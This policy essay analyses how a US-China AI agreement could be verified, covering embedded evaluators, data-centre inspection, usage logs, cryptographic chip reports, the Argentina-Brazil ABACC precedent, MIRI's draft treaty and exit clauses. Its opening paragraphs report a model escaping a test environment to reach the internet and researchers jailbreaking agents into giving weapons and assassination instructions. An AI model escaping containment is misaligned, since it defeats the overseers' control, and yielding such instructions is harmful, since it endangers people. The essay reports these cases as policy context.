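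Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested in September 2026 that Chinese developers might not yet be able to see the risks that American companies describe, because their own models are less advanced. The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* reports that he thought they might need to speed up until they could. This view would give Chinese developers a reason to regard American safety tests as premature. But the previous month, according to a researcher quoted in Khanna's letter, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

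Mint's *How is China guarding its AI models?* reports that Moonshot began a review after outside researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. A Chinese company can therefore treat outsiders' findings as useful when they concern a danger it recognises, though Moonshot may have been as worried about bad publicity as about the danger.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

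In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company as the first step of Amodei's plan to slow AI development. OpenAI promised to do the same. The pledge was for third parties, which suggests specialist organisations such as METR or Apollo Research more than government officials.

Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that an embedded evaluator would have continuing access to the training process, with checkpoints triggered when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. The evaluator could notice that a company had ignored a warning or dropped an inconvenient test, which an institute that receives a nearly finished model might never learn. But the evaluator would also see training methods and failed experiments that competitors would want. No American law required such an arrangement, so a company could end it when it became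 uncomfortable.

An evaluator from an allied country might well be acceptable. In comments to an American government agency, Anthropic (2023) wanted auditors who understood the technology, could protect valuable secrets, and would catch threats "without undermining US competitiveness". A British specialist with the right clearance could meet all three conditions. Few people in Washington would believe that even a highly skilled employee of a Chinese institute met the last two.

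The company would not decide alone whether to admit a foreign evaluator. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes the promises that developers made in Seoul, which mention evaluation by companies' "home governments" and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". American export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The US government had already restricted exports of Anthropic's best models once, and it might object to a foreign evaluator the company was happy to admit.

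China would probably be at least as reluctant. Its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but according to Zhao, its rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer uses China's handling of COVID-19 to argue that after a serious AI incident, Beijing would shut outsiders out and not share what had happened. Withholding that information would be harder if a foreign evaluator were already working inside the laboratory.

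Anthropic's *Third-party testing* argues that tests must be "broadly trusted" and apply to all developers of the most advanced models. The American public might trust evaluators whom Anthropic selects and the US government tolerates, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe them. Britain trusted engineers paid by Huawei because it had vetted them and chose what they examined. Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other that much control over an evaluator in one of its laboratories.

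## Designs that limit what inspectors learn or change who inspects

Researchers have proposed making foreign inspection of AI more acceptable by limiting what inspectors can learn or by changing who inspects.

These proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same commitment. Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Either country could go ahead with any run it declared, so each government would get warning of the other's largest projects without having to stop its own.

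*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the work of checking an AI agreement into two tasks. One is to confirm that declared runs are what the developer said they were, and the other is to confirm that nobody has carried out an undeclared run. Checks inside known data centres cannot reveal a hidden data centre, so governments would still depend on satellites, spies, staff interviews and whistleblowers to find one. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but a small, loyal team could defeat both.

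### Inspectors in the data centre

Governments could start on-site inspections sooner than any other check, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. But counting the chips in a building does not show what they are computing.

Inspectors could limit how chips are used by controlling the cables between them. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only a little text. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to watch the hardware but would not need to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor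 changes to existing equipment. The limit would need revising if developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

Inspectors may also remember what they see, and Harack and colleagues point out that a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's. For disputes that software cannot settle, they suggest letting a human assessor study agreed material in a sealed facility and send out a single answer, compliant or not, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. The assessor might then be banned from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In the most extreme version, the assessor would live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues admit looks unworkable in most cases.

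### Usage records for a joint secretariat

Daley would rely mainly on records. National law would make laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident logs of how they used their chips. A secretariat run by both governments would receive narrow reports drawn from these logs, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if the two did not match.

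The secretariat would be checking whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a forbidden run. Let N be the number of data centres, C the number of operations each can perform in a given period, and u the share of that work which the records leave unexplained. An undeclared run above the threshold T cannot fit into the period if

u × N × C < T.

In an invented example, a data centre has 10,000 advanced chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so it can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If T is 10^25, the operator could leave up to 32 per cent of the centre's work unexplained without raising suspicion. If 20 such data centres could train one model together, the limit would fall to 1.6 per cent.

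The records might also be false. The secretariat could repeat a sample of the recorded work and compare the results, but it would need a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak. Sensors on the power supply could help check the total amount of work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists two unsolved problems. A cheat might design code and data to pass the check when only part of the work is repeated, and engineers need better estimates of how much work a cluster could have done at its most efficient. Companies could start keeping records soon, but nobody can yet reliably verify them.

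Even truthful records reveal more than whether the rules were followed. Frequent gaps might show that a country's computing supply is unreliable. Daley warns that analysts could combine the reports with satellite images, hiring and scientific publications to work out when a new model is due.

### Cryptographic reports from the chips

Cryptography could let a developer prove what it ran without showing the work to its rival. The proof would rest on a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but the developer cannot later present a different file without the mismatch showing. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

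1. During training, the hardware issues commitments for the code, the data and the results.
2. The developer later sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, then run tests whose code both sides have been able to review.
4. Both governments receive the test results, and the centre deletes the files.

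If the commitments cover all the hardware in a data centre, they can show that the declared run took place and that the hardware ran nothing else. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that fully achieves this.

The commitments could come from the AI chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 already has confidential computing, a feature that protects code and data while the chip is using them. But a government with physical access to the chip might break that protection. Engineers also cannot examine the whole structure of a leading chip without destroying it, so a Chinese specialist could not rule out a hidden function in an American one. Beijing summoned Nvidia over the H20 because it worried about such a function.

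A separate device that records traffic between the chips would avoid this problem. It could be simple enough for the two countries to manufacture together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of concentrated work. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one version of a secure add-on processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that states could get round both kinds of hardware until research has advanced substantially. This caution seems justified, because engineers have yet to build many of the parts or test them against attacks.

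Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, might one day make the neutral data centre unnecessary. They currently require far too much computation to use on this scale.

| Check | What it can prove | What else outsiders may learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and how they are connected | The site's layout and security, and whatever visitors remember | Ready for declared sites |
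| Usage records | That declared work fills the chips' time, if the records are true | Capacity, outages and the timing of experiments | Records possible soon; reliable checks need research |
| Cryptographic reports | That the declared code and data are what ran | Patterns in repeated reports | Some parts exist, but not yet secure against a state |

### Daley's test for a monitoring system

Daley argues that both the technology and the institution's rules should make evidence of compliance separable from everything else, because inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not see are not enough. The inspected country should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls this property "filterability". Visiting inspectors largely fail this test because nobody can audit what they remember. A secretariat can come closer to passing if it receives only narrow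 reports and deletes them on schedule, and the cryptographic method comes closest.

Filterability would help slow the loop that Daley describes, in which fear of spying and demands for proof strengthen each other. Better monitoring can speed the loop up. If Washington buys software that extracts more from each report, it may catch more violations, but China cannot tell what else the software finds, so it assumes the worst and offers less data. The range of terms that both would accept then shrinks.

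This argument is much stronger for detailed logs than for simple answers. If 50 data centres each sent one yes-or-no answer every quarter, five years of reports would contain 1,000 bits, far too few to carry a model that fills gigabytes or more. But the data centre in the earlier example could finish a run of 10^25 operations in 29 days, so a quarterly report might arrive after the developer had trained and copied the model. Daley points out that such a system provides information rather than a warning. Weekly answers would solve that problem, but they would give analysts 13 times as many answers to study.

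Daley therefore wants engineers to measure what a system leaks when someone questions it repeatedly and combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how a whole regime would perform against a hostile state. The agreement's safeguards also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. Daley also wants a jointly trusted panel to test claims about cheating, keep its methods secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. This could make it harder for opponents to present every imagined evasion as proof that the agreement was worthless.

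Such joint work has been done before, when an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. AI negotiators cannot wait that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially.

These designs don't determine where the threshold should be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between whether a developer obeyed a technical rule and whether the rule reduces the danger. The right threshold also changes over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a run of about 3.7 × 10^23 operations in three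 years' time would produce what 10^25 produces now. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold, and a country with no say in those decisions could still object to being excluded, however well the cryptography protected its secrets.

### Four kinds of inspector

The table shows how changing the inspector affects each objection, with cryptographic reports for comparison.

| Design | Intrusion | Confidentiality | Exclusion | Unverifiability |
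|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors from the rival state | Worse | Worse | No effect | Strong answer |
| Inspectors from both states | Partial answer | Partial answer | Answered for those two states only | Strong answer, unless one side can block them |
| International agency | Depends on its staff and who controls it | Little effect | Answered if members vote on the rules | Partial answer |
| National bodies that check each other | Fairly strong answer | Fairly strong answer | Partial answer | Weak answer |
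| Cryptographic reports | Partial answer | Strong answer if the hardware is secure | No effect | Strong answer for known sites only |

Governments generally trust their own inspectors most, which is the main argument for letting rivals inspect each other. Joint control gives up some of that confidence in return for protection against theft. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre and think a neutral country would be among the best hosts. Nothing would normally enter or leave the centre unless both sides agreed, and each side might keep the right to wipe the computers if it feared a theft.

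An international agency becomes more useful when three or more countries have to share information and costs. It can also give smaller members a vote. Members need to see enough of the agency's work to trust it, but the agency must also keep their secrets, which UNSCOM failed to do in Iraq.

Under the fourth arrangement, each country's own regulator carries out the inspections, and outsiders assess the regulator. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, send experts to assess one another in this way. Harack and colleagues expect inspected governments to like such arrangements and their rivals to want more direct evidence. The rivals would have good reason to want it, because local interests can undermine even a sincere national regulator. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, some local governments under-reported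 emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own teams. A province might similarly protect an AI laboratory that brought it jobs and prestige.

### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) combines several of these arrangements. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule, and both were developing ways to enrich uranium outside full international inspection. Both refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for the same reason India did.

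The political relationship improved before the inspections began. After both countries returned to civilian government, their presidents visited each other's formerly secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded ABACC, based in Rio de Janeiro, to verify compliance.

Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of the commission that governs ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. The posts of secretary and deputy secretary alternate between the two nationalities every year. The agency borrows inspectors from national institutions and sends them to plants in the other country. Each country is therefore inspected by nationals of its former rival, but they work for an agency in which it has an equal share.

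Other countries might have suspected Argentina and Brazil of covering for each other. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that took effect in 1994. It requires the IAEA to take account of ABACC's work and avoid duplicating it unnecessarily, but also to reach its own conclusions. In practice, the two agencies coordinate inspections and share some equipment.

ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency run by Brazil and Argentina, answered the objection that inspected countries have no say in the rules, because both countries helped design it. Each country inspected the other, which made it harder to call the inspections intrusive, and the IAEA's involvement reassured outsiders. Confidentiality remained a problem. In 2004 Brazil used panels to hide the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors, and the eventual compromise still kept the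 machines largely out of view. For years both countries also declined to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and cited ABACC as one reason, so a regional body that makes inspection acceptable can also help its members resist stricter inspection.

The United States and China could easily copy ABACC's alternating posts and exchange of inspectors, but the conditions would be harder to copy. Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their rivalry, and neither had a nuclear weapon to give up. ABACC is therefore better evidence that joint inspection can strengthen an existing political settlement than that it can produce one. AI also has no counterpart to the IAEA that could check a Chinese-American agency on behalf of everyone else.

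### MIRI's draft agreement as third countries might see it

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation worried about human extinction from AI, have drafted a full agreement that the United States and China would lead. It aims to prevent anyone from developing AI far more capable than people until this can be done safely, which could take decades.

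The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. These limits are low enough that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 operations in about a week, though they would need about two years to reach 10^24.

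The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which must act by consensus. Each could veto decisions by the technical body that sets thresholds and runs the system. That body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments so each could draw its own conclusions. This helps address the two countries' doubts about cheating, but it is nearly the opposite of what Daley recommends.

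A Brazilian university that wanted to train a Portuguese-language model with 10^23 operations would have to give the technical body supervised access to its code and data, and either an American or a Chinese inspector could stop the project. The American and Chinese governments would learn about the model, but Brazil would have no right to the same information about their projects. The university might find the cryptographic method reassuring, but Brazil would still have had no vote on the threshold.

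The rules on surprise inspections are also unequal. Any member could request one, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. The draft rules would let the United States and China each block an inspection of their own sites, but would not let Brazil do the same. The two powers could still watch each other through their intelligence services, but few other countries have comparable means of watching them.

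Countries that stayed out would still face enforcement. Members would restrict chip exports to non-members. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage or even bomb facilities that they believed were developing forbidden AI, including in countries that had never joined. Other members would have to accept such an attack as legitimate if it was measured. The council would review it afterwards, but because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. To a third country, this could look even more unequal than the nuclear treaty that Argentina, Brazil and India refused to sign.

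Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, presents a different problem because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the model of its nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could bring Taiwan's chip factories under inspection without settling its status, though Taiwan would still have no seat on the council.

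Scher and colleagues defend the concentration of power mainly by arguing that no agreement would work without the United States and China, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. The draft lets the council add members and invite other countries to its debates. Council members would pay the regular budget, and other countries could receive access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If AI threatens everyone's survival, a third country might reasonably prefer an unfair agreement to none. But the two powers would need that country's police and customs officers to find hidden chips, and resentful officials may not search thoroughly.

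The draft could answer more of the objection about exclusion without making the two powers rely on anyone else's inspectors. For example, a wider assembly could vote on thresholds, and inspectors from other countries could join visits to American and Chinese sites. Dong's call for joint design would also help if it included third countries. But decisions would be slower, which could be dangerous if a new training method suddenly made the old threshold too high.

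### The right to leave

An exit clause lowers the sovereignty cost (S in the joining condition). Without one, a country can usually leave a treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties only if all the parties agree, or if the parties' intentions or the nature of the treaty imply a right to leave. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only in narrow cases.

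The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defences let a member withdraw if it stated which extraordinary events had led it to do so. The government still makes the decision but has to explain it. Others may not accept the explanation. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Finke would combine such a clause with a fixed initial period. A new organisation, founded at the start, would use that time to work out under what conditions larger training runs could safely resume. A fixed end date alone would be simpler and easy to verify, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. Letting a panel of experts decide when the danger had passed might be more accurate, but governments could see this as another loss of sovereignty, because they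 might weigh unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the experts.

The recommended notice period of four months is based on how fast a data centre can be built. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could be free to respond by the time it finished. Four months is short compared with the notice periods in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study, and it would have to be shorter still if construction became faster.

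If every party can leave easily, each can also rely less on the others' promises. Harack and colleagues show how the location of hardware can give a country more to lose by leaving. If both countries kept some of their chips in a neutral data centre, either could lose access to them by walking out. Chips could also require regular licences to keep working, and the effect of leaving would then depend on who issued them. A government that licensed its own country's chips could leave with them still working. If its rival issued the licences, leaving might disable the chips, and the licence would closely resemble the remote switch that Beijing fears. Several parties could share the power to issue licences, but if all of them had to consent, each would have a veto.

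If the United States or China left an agreement, it would still have its own chip designers and large stocks of hardware. A smaller country that left MIRI's proposed coalition would face the export controls, and possibly the attacks, that the draft allows against outsiders. A formal right to withdraw would therefore do much less to protect the smaller country's sovereignty.
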